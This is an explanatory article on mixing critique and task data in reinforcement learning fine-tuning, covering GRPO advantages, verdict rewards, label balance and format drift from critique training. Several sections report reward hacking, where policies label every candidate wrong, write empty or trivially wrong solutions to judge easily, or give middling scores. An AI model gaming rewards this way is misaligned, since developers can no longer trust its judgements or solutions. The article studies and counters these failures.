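# Mixing critique data with task data in reinforcement learning fine-tuning

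## Task data, critique data and how reinforcement learning uses them

In reinforcement learning fine-tuning, a language model writes answers to prompts, a scoring procedure grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Most of the prompts ask the model to solve a problem, such as writing a program or finding a number. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups added prompts that show the model a problem with a finished solution and ask whether the solution is correct. Mixing critique data with task data means using both kinds of prompt in one training run, usually in a fixed proportion. The aim is a model that judges solutions well and still solves problems at least as well as a model trained only to solve them. Experimental results differ on how much practice in judging helps with solving, and on when it hurts.

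### One problem, two prompts

A small programming problem, for example, might be to write a Python function that takes a list of integers and returns the second-largest distinct value, or `None` if the list has fewer than two distinct values. When this problem is used as task data, the model receives it exactly as stated, reasons, and writes a program. A script then runs the program on a set of tests, and four are enough for this problem.

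| Input | Right answer |
|---|---|
| `[3, 1, 2]` | `2` |
| `[-1, -2]` | `-2` |
| `[5, 5, 4]` | `4` |
| `[7]` | `None` |

As critique data, the same problem arrives with a program attached:

```python
def second_largest(nums):
    return sorted(nums)[-2]
```

The model must now judge whether this program is correct. *Critique-Coder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used a template like this to train coding models. The template contains the question, the submitted solution, and instructions to judge whether the solution fully meets the specification and to finish with a T or an F inside a conclusion marker. A good response would point out that the program returns 5 instead of 4 for `[5, 5, 4]`, because the second-to-last element after sorting is a 5, and that it crashes on a list with one element, and would then end with F.

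The attached program passes two of four tests, so the correct verdict is F. But a model can earn full reward on the critique prompt without writing any working code, which causes much of the later trouble.

### From imitation to checkable rewards

The older way to teach either skill is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect good outputs, written by people or by a stronger model, and train the model to raise the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in them. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, compares this method with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning gives every token of every example a weight of 1, while in reinforcement learning the weight depends on how well the output scored. That weight can be negative, in which case training makes the output less likely.

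Reinforcement learning also differs in where the outputs come from, because the model writes them itself during training. Researchers call the model in this role the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output given a prompt. The method needs a way to score what the policy writes, but nobody has to supply example programs or critiques.

For some problems, a simple script can do the scoring, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) lists the main kinds of check: matching an answer against a known one, running code against tests, and confirming that the output follows a formatting constraint. In the programming example, the script runs the code when the example is used as task data, but only compares the policy's T or F with a label prepared beforehand when it is used as critique data.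 *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) treats solving and judging as two instances of one framework. The algorithm is the same for both, but judging adds a candidate solution to the input and uses a correctness label as the reference instead of a right answer.

### GRPO, step by step

That algorithm is usually Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath*. Its predecessor, PPO, needs a second model of about the same size as the policy to predict the reward. GRPO instead samples several outputs for the same prompt and uses their average reward as the prediction.

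Suppose the policy writes eight programs for the second-largest problem, which is also the number of samples per prompt that Ruan and colleagues used. Score them all-or-nothing: 1 for passing all four tests, 0 otherwise. Say three programs pass and five fail. GRPO then gives each output $i$ an advantage, a measure of how much better it did than its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

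The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375. The standard deviation of three ones and five zeros is $\sqrt{0.375 \times 0.625} \approx 0.484$. Each passing program therefore gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.375)/0.484 \approx +1.29$, and each failing program gets $(0 - 0.375)/0.484 \approx -0.77$. The eight advantages add up to zero. Mroueh derived a formula for rewards of 0 and 1 that gives the same values. If a fraction $p$ of the group succeeds, each success gets $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each failure gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$.

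On a hard prompt where only one program in eight passes, that program gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure gets about −0.38, so a rare success has a large effect on the policy. On an easy prompt where seven of eight pass, the one failure gets about −2.65. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update.

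Ruan and colleagues give partial credit by rewarding a program with the fraction of tests it passes, so the buggy one-liner above would earn 0.5. In a group with three perfect programs, two copies of the one-liner and three programs that fail every test, the mean reward is also 0.5. The one-liner's advantage is therefore zero, and training neither encourages nor discourages it.

The last step is the update. Each token $t$ of output $i$ gets a term

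$$u_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

and GRPO averages these terms, first over the tokens of each output and then over the outputs of the group. It adjusts the policy's parameters to increase

$$\mathrm{mean}_i\big(\mathrm{mean}_t\,u_{i,t}\big)\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the new policy, divided by its probability under the policy that generated the output. Where the advantage is positive, raising a token's probability raises the total, but only up to a limit. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, if a token in a passing program had probability 0.40, raising it above 0.48 brings no further gain. The final term, weighted by $\beta$, penalises distance from a reference copy of the model, usually the model before training.

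$A_i$ has no token index, so in this form of GRPO a passing program's advantage applies equally to the reasoning before the code, the code itself and the layout of the answer. The same holds on a critique prompt. If six of eight critiques of the one-liner end in F and two end in T, the six get +0.58 each and the two get −1.73 each, and the update changes the probabilities of the tokens in those critiques.

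### Why train one model for both jobs

One reason to teach models to judge outputs is to help people supervise models. People train models partly by rating their outputs, and these ratings lose value when the outputs are too long or difficult for people to check. A model that points out flaws could help the raters.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues tested this at OpenAI with summaries of short texts in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained a single model on summarising and critiquing together, using supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and no reinforcement learning. They argued that joint training leaves no capability gap between the two roles, so the critic should also be able to find any mistake the summariser "knows about". Reviewers who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than reviewers who worked alone. When a summary contained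 a deliberately hidden flaw, reviewers with assistance found it 45% of the time, against 27% without. The share of reviewers' criticisms that were valid hardly changed (71% with assistance, 73% without). However, people can check summaries like these unaided in about ten minutes, so the experiment supports the idea but doesn't test it on work that people can't check themselves.

Saunders and colleagues also distinguished between generating an answer, discriminating (stating whether an answer has flaws) and critiquing (naming a flaw in words), a distinction that later work has partly lost. In the programming example, generating means writing the function, discriminating means answering F, and critiquing means explaining that duplicates break the program. A model can be better at one of these tasks than another. To compare discriminating with critiquing, the researchers sampled pairs of answers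 and picked the better one in each pair, once by the model's discrimination score and once by the severity of the flaws its critiques named. They then measured how much each pick improved on an average answer. Discrimination did better on summaries and logic puzzles, which suggests that the models could detect flaws they did not put into words. Critiques did better on addition and reading comprehension.

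*Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of joint training on mathematics, uses "critique" for both discriminating and critiquing. Ruan and colleagues use the word in the same broad way. In both studies the policy writes an explanation but the reward depends only on the verdict, so in the older vocabulary they reward discrimination.

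A more recent reason for combining the jobs comes from mathematical proofs, which often have no final answer for a script to match, so something else has to assess the reasoning. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found that their proof-writing model tended to declare its own proofs correct even when a separate verifier model easily found errors. They then trained it to follow each proof with an assessment of that proof. The reward gave a weight of 0.76 to the proof's quality and 0.24 to the assessment, so admitting an error earned more reward than falsely claiming success. The resulting model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. That score reflects the whole system, including a large search at test time, so it does not show how much the self-assessment contributed.

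Training a model to judge solutions may also teach it to solve problems. To decide whether the one-liner is correct, a model has to work out the right answers and think of lists that might break it, which also helps when writing the function. Chen and colleagues report that models trained only to judge their own mathematical solutions did about as well, on average, as models trained only to solve. Training on solving improved judging less reliably. When three models judged another system's solutions, training on solving left the smallest model's score about the same, lowered the middle one's from 59.8% to 55.2%, and raised the largest one's from 64.5% to 68.8%. Training on judging improved all three. Some work still rewards the two skills separately. *ReSI-Math* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) pairs a solver reward on selected problems with separate judge training on cases where the model's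 verdict disagreed with an external checker.

### Format shift and overfocus on judging

The opposite concern is that a model trained too much on judging will keep judging when a user wants a solution. This concern covers two faults that look different in the model's outputs.

Format shift is a move towards the output form of the training data. When the policy is given the second-largest problem with no program attached, it replies with remarks on what a submission would need and a conclusion marker containing T, so the tests have no function to run. One can measure this shift by counting the outputs from which a script can extract a program. In *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) call a similar effect in models that learn to imitate critiques "output-format drift".

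A model that overfocuses on judging spends too much of its effort on assessment. Its reply may have the right form, but most of it assesses possible approaches, returns several times to whether sorting is safe, and reaches the length limit with the function half written. Detecting this requires reading the reasoning, or at least counting unfinished answers and estimating how much of the text is assessment. A long assessment followed by a correct program is not a fault, because any good solution includes some checking. One problem also doesn't imply the other, since a model could answer with a bare verdict after only two lines of analysis.

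Ruan and colleagues say they keep most of their training data as ordinary tasks because of the risk of "format shift" and of a bias toward "evaluative behaviors". A benchmark score alone cannot confirm either problem, because a response with no program fails the tests just as a wrong program does.

### What "worse at the task" can mean

Claims that critique training harms problem solving are based on different comparisons. The model may solve problems worse than it did before training. It may have improved, but less than it would have with the same budget of reinforcement learning on task data alone (task-only RL). Or it may still solve the target problems well but have become worse at following instructions in general.

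Two studies ran reinforcement learning on critique data alone and measured problem solving afterwards. The scores are benchmark averages in percent.

| Study and model | Before RL | Critique-only RL | Task-only RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, programming | 44.8 | 44.5 | 45.7 |
| Yang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 41.6 | 48.3 | 56.7 |

In the programming study, critique-only training ended below both alternatives, but its drop of 0.3 points from the starting model is too small to count as clear damage. In the mathematics study, it produced a gain of 6.7 points, compared with 15.1 for task-only RL, so it was harmful only in the sense that the training budget would have been better spent on task-only RL. The starting score of 41.6 is not that of the untouched base model, because Yang and colleagues had already fine-tuned their model on 1,339 written critiques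 before measuring it.

General instruction following needs its own test, because it can get worse while scores on the target task improve. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues examined a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters after Critique Fine-Tuning, a supervised method in which a model imitates critiques written by another model. Its average on mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.3 to 43.5, but its score on IFEval, a benchmark of instruction following, fell from 76.9 to 55.6.

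## How critique examples are built and rewarded

Developers build a critique example in stages, from finding a candidate solution to rewarding the verdict. At several stages, a policy can earn reward without learning to judge solutions, and much of the design work goes into preventing this.

### From problem to reward

The candidate program for the second-largest problem could come from another model, an earlier training run or the policy itself. *Critique to Verify* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trained a mathematics solver with reinforcement learning and used the solver's solutions from that training as candidates for a separate judge.

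The label comes from the same rule that would score the problem as task data, such as the four tests that gave the one-line program its F. The label is only as good as the rule, though. This program is also faulty:

```python
def second_largest(nums):
    if len(nums) < 2:
        return None
    return sorted(set(nums))[-2]
```

The program passes all four tests and so gets the label T, but it crashes on `[5, 5]`, where the right answer is `None`. A policy that identifies the crash and answers F receives no reward. The same problem occurs in mathematics when a faulty derivation ends in the right number, because the script compares only final answers.

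Labels are even less reliable when there is no reference answer. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) treated the most common answer among the policy's own samples as correct, and dropped a problem if the policy, acting as judge, mostly rejected that answer. With a small Qwen3 model, the labels were right about 75% of the time early in training and 88% late in training.

The prompt then specifies a fixed ending for the critique so that a script can find the verdict. Yang and colleagues, whose joint training on mathematics provides most of the evidence here, ask for a step-by-step check followed by the word "Conclusion" and either "right" or "wrong". Shao and colleagues require two set phrases and a boxed score. They multiply the accuracy reward by a format reward of 0 or 1, so an accurate score in the wrong format receives no reward.

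Base models often fail to follow the required format, so some teams begin with supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 write 1,885 critiques and kept the 1,339 with the right format and verdict. Yang, Guo and colleagues did not need a stronger model. They showed a small model the reference solution, told it not to mention that solution in its critique, and kept only critiques with correct verdicts.

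Finally, the script compares the verdict with the label. Yang and colleagues give a reward of 0.7 for a match and 0 otherwise, while a correct solution on task data earns 1. Other teams ask for a graded score instead. In *$V_1$* (2026), a study of joint training on programming problems, the policy rates two solutions at once, and a script rescales each rating to between 0 and 1. When the reward increased as the score got closer to the label, the policy learned to give every solution a middling score such as 0.5. The remedy was to reward only scores within 0.2 of the label. A right-or-wrong verdict avoids this problem because it has no middle value, but it has other weaknesses.

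### Label balance

Suppose 80% of the candidates are wrong, and a judge earns 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one. A judge that always answers "wrong" without reading the candidates averages 0.8. A judge that reads them and is correct 75% of the time, on right and wrong candidates alike, averages 0.75. The training reward therefore favours the judge that hasn't learned to tell right candidates from wrong ones. With equal numbers of right and wrong candidates, the first judge averages 0.5 and the second still averages 0.75.

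GRPO does not remove this pull, even though it compares critiques only with others of the same candidate. If a policy ignores the candidate and answers "wrong" with probability $q$, each prompt with a wrong candidate pushes $q$ up and each prompt with a right candidate pushes it down. Both pushes are proportional to $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, so $q$ rises when 80% of the prompts have wrong candidates. As $q$ approaches 1, all the critiques in almost every group give the same verdict, so the verdict reward provides hardly any signal to correct the policy.

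Yang and colleagues give a more general argument for policies that do read the candidate. Let $s$ be the share of candidates that are right, $P_1$ the policy's accuracy on right candidates and $P_2$ its accuracy on wrong ones. The expected reward is

$$0.7\,\big[s\,P_1 + (1-s)\,P_2\big]$$

They assume that over a few training steps $P_1 + P_2$ stays near some constant $C$, so that a policy gets better on one kind of candidate at the expense of the other. Substituting $P_2 = C - P_1$ gives

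$$0.7\,\big[(2s-1)\,P_1 + (1-s)\,C\big]$$

If $s$ is below one half, $2s-1$ is negative, and the policy is rewarded for getting worse at recognising correct solutions. During training of Qwen2.5-7B, $s$ rose from about 0.1 to about 0.45, so $2s-1$ rose from about −0.8 to about −0.1. The incentive to answer "wrong" became much weaker but never reversed.

Their remedy is to filter the solutions the policy writes for each problem. If all the solutions are right or all are wrong, the filter discards them. Otherwise, it keeps one right and one wrong solution, chosen at random. Filtering also limits the volume of critique data. With their settings of five solutions per problem and five critiques per solution, each problem produces at most ten critiques, compared with up to 25 without filtering.

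They compared the filter with random sampling, with and without adjusted rewards. If $s$ is the share of candidate solutions that are right, the adjusted reward is $0.35/s$ for recognising a right solution and $0.35/(1-s)$ for recognising a wrong one. When 80% of candidates are wrong, these rewards are 1.75 and about 0.44, so a judge that always answers "wrong" averages 0.35, the same as one that always answers "right". The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy, in percent, over five mathematics benchmarks.

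| Choice of candidates | Solving | Judging |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 57.3 | 74.9 |
| Random sampling, adjusted rewards | 58.0 | 77.4 |
| Filter | 59.3 | 78.6 |

The judging tests contain equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a bias towards "wrong" cannot inflate those scores. Random sampling scores 3.7 points below the filter in judging and 2.0 points below it in solving. Adjusting the rewards recovers 2.5 points in judging but only 0.7 in solving. Balance therefore seems to account for most of the improvement in judging. The rest of the improvement in solving may come from other effects of the filter, such as dropping problems that the policy always or never solves. But this is one comparison on one model, and differences of about a point could be chance. Even random sampling ended slightly above the 56.7 of task-only RL, so imbalance made the critique data less useful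 but not harmful.

Other teams have run into the same bias. Yang, Guo and colleagues had more wrong candidates than right ones and found that their judge readily defaulted to labelling every candidate false, so they sampled the two kinds equally. *SCI-Verifier* (2025), which describes a judge for scientific answers, also balances right and wrong candidates to keep the model from relying on how common each label is.

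Developers can also deliberately bias the verdicts by rewarding the two kinds of correct verdict differently. Yang and colleagues tried a reward of 0.8 for catching a wrong solution and 0.6 for recognising a right one. Under these rewards, an unsure policy should answer "right" only if it estimates more than a 57% chance that the solution is right. As expected, the solutions that the trained model approved were more often right, but the model also rejected more right solutions. Swapping the two rewards had the opposite effect.

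Balancing right and wrong student answers may help for a reason unrelated to verdict rewards. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues varied only this mix in an experiment with Critique-Guided Distillation, their supervised method. A student model sees a problem, its own earlier answer and a teacher model's critique, and learns to write the teacher's revised answer. It never has to produce a critique or a verdict, so habitually answering "wrong" would bring it no reward. The researchers trained five models on 25,000 examples each, with right student answers making up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the mix. The even split gave the best benchmark average, 39.9%, compared with 38.6% for only right answers and 36.8% for only wrong ones.

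Their explanation is that a student needs both kinds of example to learn to tell good reasoning from bad. The experiment does not test that directly, and the labels came from the teacher's conclusions, which can be wrong. They also say that an even split may not be the best mix everywhere. Still, the result suggests that a set containing only errors is a poor choice even when there is no reward to exploit.

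### Noise in verdict rewards

Balanced labels prevent a policy from scoring well by always giving the same verdict, but random guessing still earns half of the available reward on average. Critique rewards are therefore noisier than task rewards, because a policy that reasons badly about a candidate solution still has an even chance of giving the right verdict, while bad reasoning about a mathematics problem seldom produces the right number.

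Suppose a fraction $k$ of critiques rest on sound analysis and always reach the right verdict, while the rest are guesses that are right half the time. The policy's accuracy is then $k + (1-k)/2$, and guesses make up $(1-k)/(1+k)$ of the rewarded critiques. At 80% accuracy, $k$ is 0.6 and a quarter of the rewarded critiques are guesses. In the earlier example of eight critiques of the one-line program, six ended in F and each got an advantage of +0.58. If two of those six had wrongly claimed that the program fails on negative numbers, training would have reinforced that claim as strongly as the correct remark about duplicates.

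Shao and colleagues point to this weakness in judging proofs, where a model can earn full reward for the right score while inventing faults. *ProofVerifier* (2026), a study of training judges for written proofs, describes a more extreme case in which training runs occasionally collapsed. Shortly before a collapse, the reasoning in the critiques often became visibly odd, although the final verdict could still be correct. A reward based only on the verdict would not reflect this change.

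One remedy is to test whether a critique is useful. Yang and colleagues give the policy the problem, the candidate and the critique, and ask for a revised solution. If the critique found the real fault, the revision is more likely to be right. With $n$ revisions of which $k$ are right, they add a bonus of $0.7\,k/n$ to the verdict reward if the critique called the candidate wrong, and $0.1\,k/n$ if it called the candidate right. They used $n=1$ to save computation, which leads to these total rewards:

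| Candidate | Verdict | Revision is right | Revision is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | "wrong" | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| wrong | "right" | 0.1 | 0 |
| right | "right" | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| right | "wrong" | 0.7 | 0 |

In the top row, a critique that leads to a repair earns twice the reward of a lucky guess, as intended. With this bonus, Qwen2.5-7B improved at both solving and judging, in joint training and in critique-only training. A single revision is a noisy measure of critique quality, because the policy may fail to act on a good critique, or ignore a bad one and solve the problem from scratch.

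The bottom row is more worrying because a critique that calls a correct solution wrong still earns 0.7 if the revision is correct, only 0.1 less than correct approval. Suppose the policy cannot tell whether a candidate is correct, and revision preserves every correct solution and repairs 30% of the wrong ones. Answering "wrong" then earns about 0.81 on average and answering "right" about 0.42, so the bonus restores some of the bias toward "wrong" that the filter removes. Accuracy on balanced tests still rose, which suggests that the bonus's benefit outweighed this bias in these runs.

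The revision bonus seems to work only alongside a verdict reward. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained a separate critic whose critiques went to a fixed solver for revision. Rewarding the critic based only on the solver's answers made it better at judging either right solutions or wrong ones, and worse at the other kind. Depending on the version of the reward, the critic was either too reluctant to recommend changes, so errors survived, or too quick to recommend them, which risked spoiling right answers.

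They then trained the critic in two stages. The first rewarded only its verdicts, and the second rewarded revisions, with a smaller reward for verdicts and a penalty for moving far from the first-stage critic. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the MATH benchmark, this critic judged 82.8% of solutions correctly, against 69.3% for CTRL, an earlier method that relies on revision rewards. The two methods also use different RL algorithms, so a comparison within their own method is better evidence of the rewards' effect. Removing the verdict reward and the penalty from the second stage lowered accuracy from 82.8% to 77.7%. *RefCritic* (2025) also combines a reward for the verdict with one for the revised answer.

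Shao and colleagues checked the critique itself by training a second model on expert ratings to decide whether the faults it names exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the judge's reward by this model's output. The average quality of critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the scores less accurate. However, the quality ratings came from the same kind of model as the one used for the reward, so some of the increase may reflect critiques that such models rate highly rather than better critiques. The method also needs experts to rate critiques first, whereas the revision bonus needs only the original answer key.

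### Fixed and self-generated solutions

Developers can prepare the candidate solutions before training or have the policy write them as it learns. Fixed solutions take less compute and keep the balance of labels the developers chose, but they go out of date. For example, a policy that no longer confuses "second-largest element" with "second-largest distinct value" gains little from more programs with that bug. Self-generated solutions keep up with the policy's current mistakes, but they let the policy influence its own test material.

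Yang and colleagues compared self-generated and fixed solutions on Qwen2.5-7B. In joint training, self-generated solutions gave better results for both solving and judging. In critique-only training, where only the critiques contributed to the update, fixed solutions were far better. According to them, the policy trained on self-generated solutions seems to have learned a shortcut of writing wrong solutions, which is easy, and then labelling everything as wrong.

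It is clear why this behaviour is rewarded, but less clear how the policy learned it. The update directly targeted only critique tokens, so nothing directly reinforced writing wrong solutions. But solutions and critiques share parameters, so training on critiques could still have taught the policy to write wrong solutions. The same result could also arise by accident. Most early candidates are wrong, so the policy learns to answer "wrong". If the same updates happen to make it worse at solving, even more candidates are wrong, and that answer is rewarded more often. The experiment does not distinguish between these two explanations.

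*$V_1$* describes a similar failure in joint training, which it calls the "Empty Solution Loop". If the policy has to judge pairs in which both solutions are wrong, it may begin to write empty or trivially wrong programs because these are easy to identify as wrong, even though it also earns reward for correct programs. *$V_1$* addresses this by using only pairs with at least one correct solution. The filter that Yang and colleagues use in joint training also keeps only problems with at least one correct solution, so it may have helped protect their joint runs, along with the reward for solving.

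Balancing the labels, with one right and one wrong solution per problem, should remove the policy's incentive to write wrong answers and then label them wrong. Without balancing, a judge that always answers "wrong" gets closer to the maximum reward as more of the policy's solutions are wrong. Balanced labels make that judge correct half the time regardless of how many solutions are wrong, and writing more wrong solutions only reduces the supply of examples. If each of five solutions has a 10% chance of being right, about 41% of problems yield a usable pair. That share falls below 5% when the chance is 1%, and to zero when the policy never solves a problem.

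The experiments of Chen and colleagues fit this reasoning. They also rewarded only verdicts on self-generated solutions, yet problem-solving performance did not decline. At each step, the policy wrote eight solutions to each of 128 problems, and they kept 128 of these 1,024 candidates. They removed malformed or overlong solutions, those without a single final answer, and every problem that the policy had failed on all eight attempts. From the remainder, they selected solutions to many different problems and put equal numbers of right and wrong solutions into each mini-batch.

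The two papers do not show whether balancing made the difference. Yang and colleagues do not state whether their filter was on in the critique-only runs that failed. If it was off, the comparison between fixed and self-generated solutions was also one between balanced and unbalanced labels, because the fixed solutions were balanced. If it was on, the failures must have another cause. The starting models also differed, since Yang and colleagues used a base model after a short supervised stage, while Chen and colleagues used models already tuned to follow instructions. A direct test would train one model on its own solutions, with verdict rewards only, once with balancing and once without.

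Balancing right and wrong solutions would not stop a policy from making judging easy by writing obviously wrong ones, such as empty programs. Neither would the pairing rule in *$V_1$*, which allows a right program to be paired with an empty one. Chen and colleagues' removal of malformed solutions blocks the crudest version of this. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a large reasoning model that is trained to judge its own solutions when progress in solving stalls, with a focus on hard cases. The influence of this self-judging depends on the quality of the solutions being judged, so that poor solutions do not become an easy source of reward. The developers report faster training and better solving, but they did not measure the effect of this dependence separately.

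## Format drift when models learn to imitate critiques

The clearest evidence that critique data can damage a model comes from supervised critique training, in which a model learns to imitate another model's critiques. This method uses no rewards or samples from the policy, so its results do not carry over directly to reinforcement learning, but they do show what a model can learn from critiques besides how to judge.

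### What the loss rewards

Let $x$ be a problem, $y$ a candidate solution and $c$ a teacher model's critique with tokens $c_1, c_2, \dots$ Supervised critique training minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(c_t \mid x, y, c_1,\dots,c_{t-1})$$

For the one-line program from earlier, a teacher might write: "The student's function returns the second-to-last element after sorting. For `[5, 5, 4]` that is 5, but the right answer is 4. Conclusion: wrong." A developer wants the model to learn the remark about `[5, 5, 4]`, but the loss has a term for every token, so training also makes the opening words, the schoolteacher's tone and the closing verdict more likely.

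The loss pushes hardest on unfamiliar wording. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible next token and converts these scores into probabilities. If the teacher's token has probability $p$, the loss pushes its logit up in proportion to $1-p$. Suppose the model gives the number 4 a probability of 0.95 because it has already worked out the answer, and gives "Conclusion" a probability of 0.02 because it seldom ends a reply that way. The push on "Conclusion" is then about twenty times as strong as the push on the number (0.98 versus 0.05).

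The critique style can spread to ordinary prompts because every training prompt includes a candidate solution, so the model sees no examples of dropping the style when there is nothing to judge. Suppose a user asks for a function that finds the second-largest value and wants only code in return. A mildly affected model might open with a step-by-step analysis, give a correct function and end with "Conclusion: right". The function would still pass its tests if a script could extract it, but the model would have ignored the request for only code. A badly affected model might leave out the function.

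### Critique Fine-Tuning

The best-known version of this method comes from Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*. They took 50,000 questions with solutions from WebInstruct, a collection of mostly mathematics and science material from educational websites. They instructed GPT-4o to explain briefly whether each solution was correct and to finish with the word "Conclusion" and a verdict. It judged about 56% of the solutions correct. They then trained the student model to reproduce these critiques. In the training objective given in the paper, the student's input contains only the question and the solution, without the instruction that led GPT-4o to end with a verdict. If the training prompts followed that formula literally, the student learned to give a verdict unasked.

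At test time, the model received an ordinary problem with instructions to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. The researchers compared CFT with training the model to imitate three sets of solutions: the original WebInstruct solutions, the ones GPT-4o had approved, and solutions GPT-4o wrote. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before training | Best imitation of solutions | CFT |
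|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3 | 24.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4 | 38.2 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 50.4 | 57.1 |

Training Qwen2.5-7B to imitate the original, error-ridden solutions lowered its average score from 37.4 to 20.2, while training it to critique solutions from the same source raised the score to 48.6. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still reached 55.2 when the critiques were about as long as ordinary solutions, so longer training texts do not explain the gain. A manual check of 50 critiques found inaccuracies in roughly 20%.

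These scores limit how much the format can have drifted on mathematics problems. The trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 80.2% of the MATH benchmark, so it must usually have produced a final answer that a script could find. This may be partly because critiques of mathematics solutions often rework the problem, and so resemble solutions.

Wang, Yue and Chen also tried training on both the 50,000 critiques and 50,000 solutions from AceMath, a high-quality mathematics dataset, either mixed together or in two stages with the critiques first.

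| Training data for Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics average |
|---|---|
| Critiques only | 57.1 |
| Critiques and solutions mixed | 54.8 |
| Critiques, then solutions | 51.6 |
| Solutions only | 49.7 |

The mixture did worse than critiques alone on all six benchmarks, although it contained just as many critiques. The researchers suggest that the two training objectives may conflict. The AceMath solutions may also have been poor training material for this model, since they produced the lowest average when used alone. The experiment tested only mathematics, so it doesn't show whether the added solutions protected other abilities.

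Training on critiques did not make the model reliable at critiquing its own work. In the self-critique tests, the model checked its solutions and tried again when it found a fault, with up to eight attempts in one version. On MATH, at a low sampling temperature (little randomness in the choice of tokens), direct answers scored 78.8%, while the two versions of self-critique scored 77.2% and 77.9%. The model missed errors and rejected correct solutions. Self-critique scored higher than direct answers only on Minerva-Math at the highest temperature, and by half a point at most.

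### The fall in instruction following

The evidence of damage comes from Kapusuzoglu and colleagues, who compared CFT with their own method, Critique-Guided Distillation (CGD). They started with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which already followed instructions well. IFEval tests this ability with requirements that a script can check, such as writing a letter entirely in lowercase. The next table also includes BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. All scores are percentages.

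| Training | IFEval | BIG-Bench Hard | HumanEval | Mathematics average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9 | 48.3 | 59.7 | 41.3 |
| Imitating the dataset's answers | 76.6 | 48.0 | 57.8 | 35.5 |
| Imitating a teacher's answers | 77.5 | 47.0 | 58.7 | 43.7 |
| CFT with GPT-4o critiques | 55.6 | 44.2 | 60.3 | 43.5 |
| CGD | 76.1 | 47.1 | 64.6 | 46.9 |

Besides the fall in IFEval and the small gain in mathematics mentioned earlier, CFT lowered BIG-Bench Hard scores by 4.1 points and raised HumanEval scores slightly. The HumanEval result shows that the model still wrote functions when asked, instead of only judging. CFT mainly damaged the model's compliance with explicit requirements.

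Two sample outputs illustrate format drift. In one, the model has to decide whether multiplying a 2-by-2 matrix by a particular invertible matrix is an isomorphism, and answer "True" or "False" in a box. The CFT model correctly reasons that it is, but ends with "Conclusion: right" and no box. A script that looks for the box would mark this as a failure. The other output, about whether a certain graph exists, has the same ending. Because these examples were chosen, they show that format drift occurred but not how much of the 21-point fall it caused.

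CGD trains the student to write revised answers when given critiques as input. The loss is $-\log \pi_\theta(\hat y \mid x, y', c)$, where $x$ is the problem, $y'$ the student's earlier answer, $c$ the critique, and $\hat y$ the teacher's revision. Because critique tokens appear only in the input, the loss does not train the student to produce them. After training, the student receives only the problem.

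The critiques are probably not the reason CGD preserves instruction following, since imitating the teacher's answers with no critique in the input preserved IFEval scores just as well. The critiques do seem to help with mathematics. In a smaller experiment with about 10,000 problems and three random seeds, Kapusuzoglu and colleagues changed only the critique text. The student scored 55.5% on MATH-500 with critiques of its actual errors, 54.0% with one fixed generic sentence, and 53.3% with critiques taken from unrelated problems. CGD avoids the format problem because the student doesn't practice judging directly, which is a drawback for a developer who wants a model that both judges and solves.

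### Is the objective to blame?

Kapusuzoglu and colleagues state that CFT's decline "stems from its objective" of predicting critiques, not from badly chosen training settings. The three methods that train on answers all kept their IFEval scores within a point of the starting value, which supports this. CFT's training loss also spiked early, which they attribute to the sudden change from answering questions to critiquing answers.

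But the two models in the IFEval comparison differed in more than their training objective. The CFT model was trained on 50,000 GPT-4o critiques from the original CFT work, while CGD used 100,000 examples with a Llama 3.3 70B teacher. The CFT critiques were also of solutions from the web, whereas CGD's were of the student's own answers. The researchers trained a second CFT model with the same teacher and number of examples as CGD. It averaged 41.5 on mathematics, but they give no IFEval score for it.

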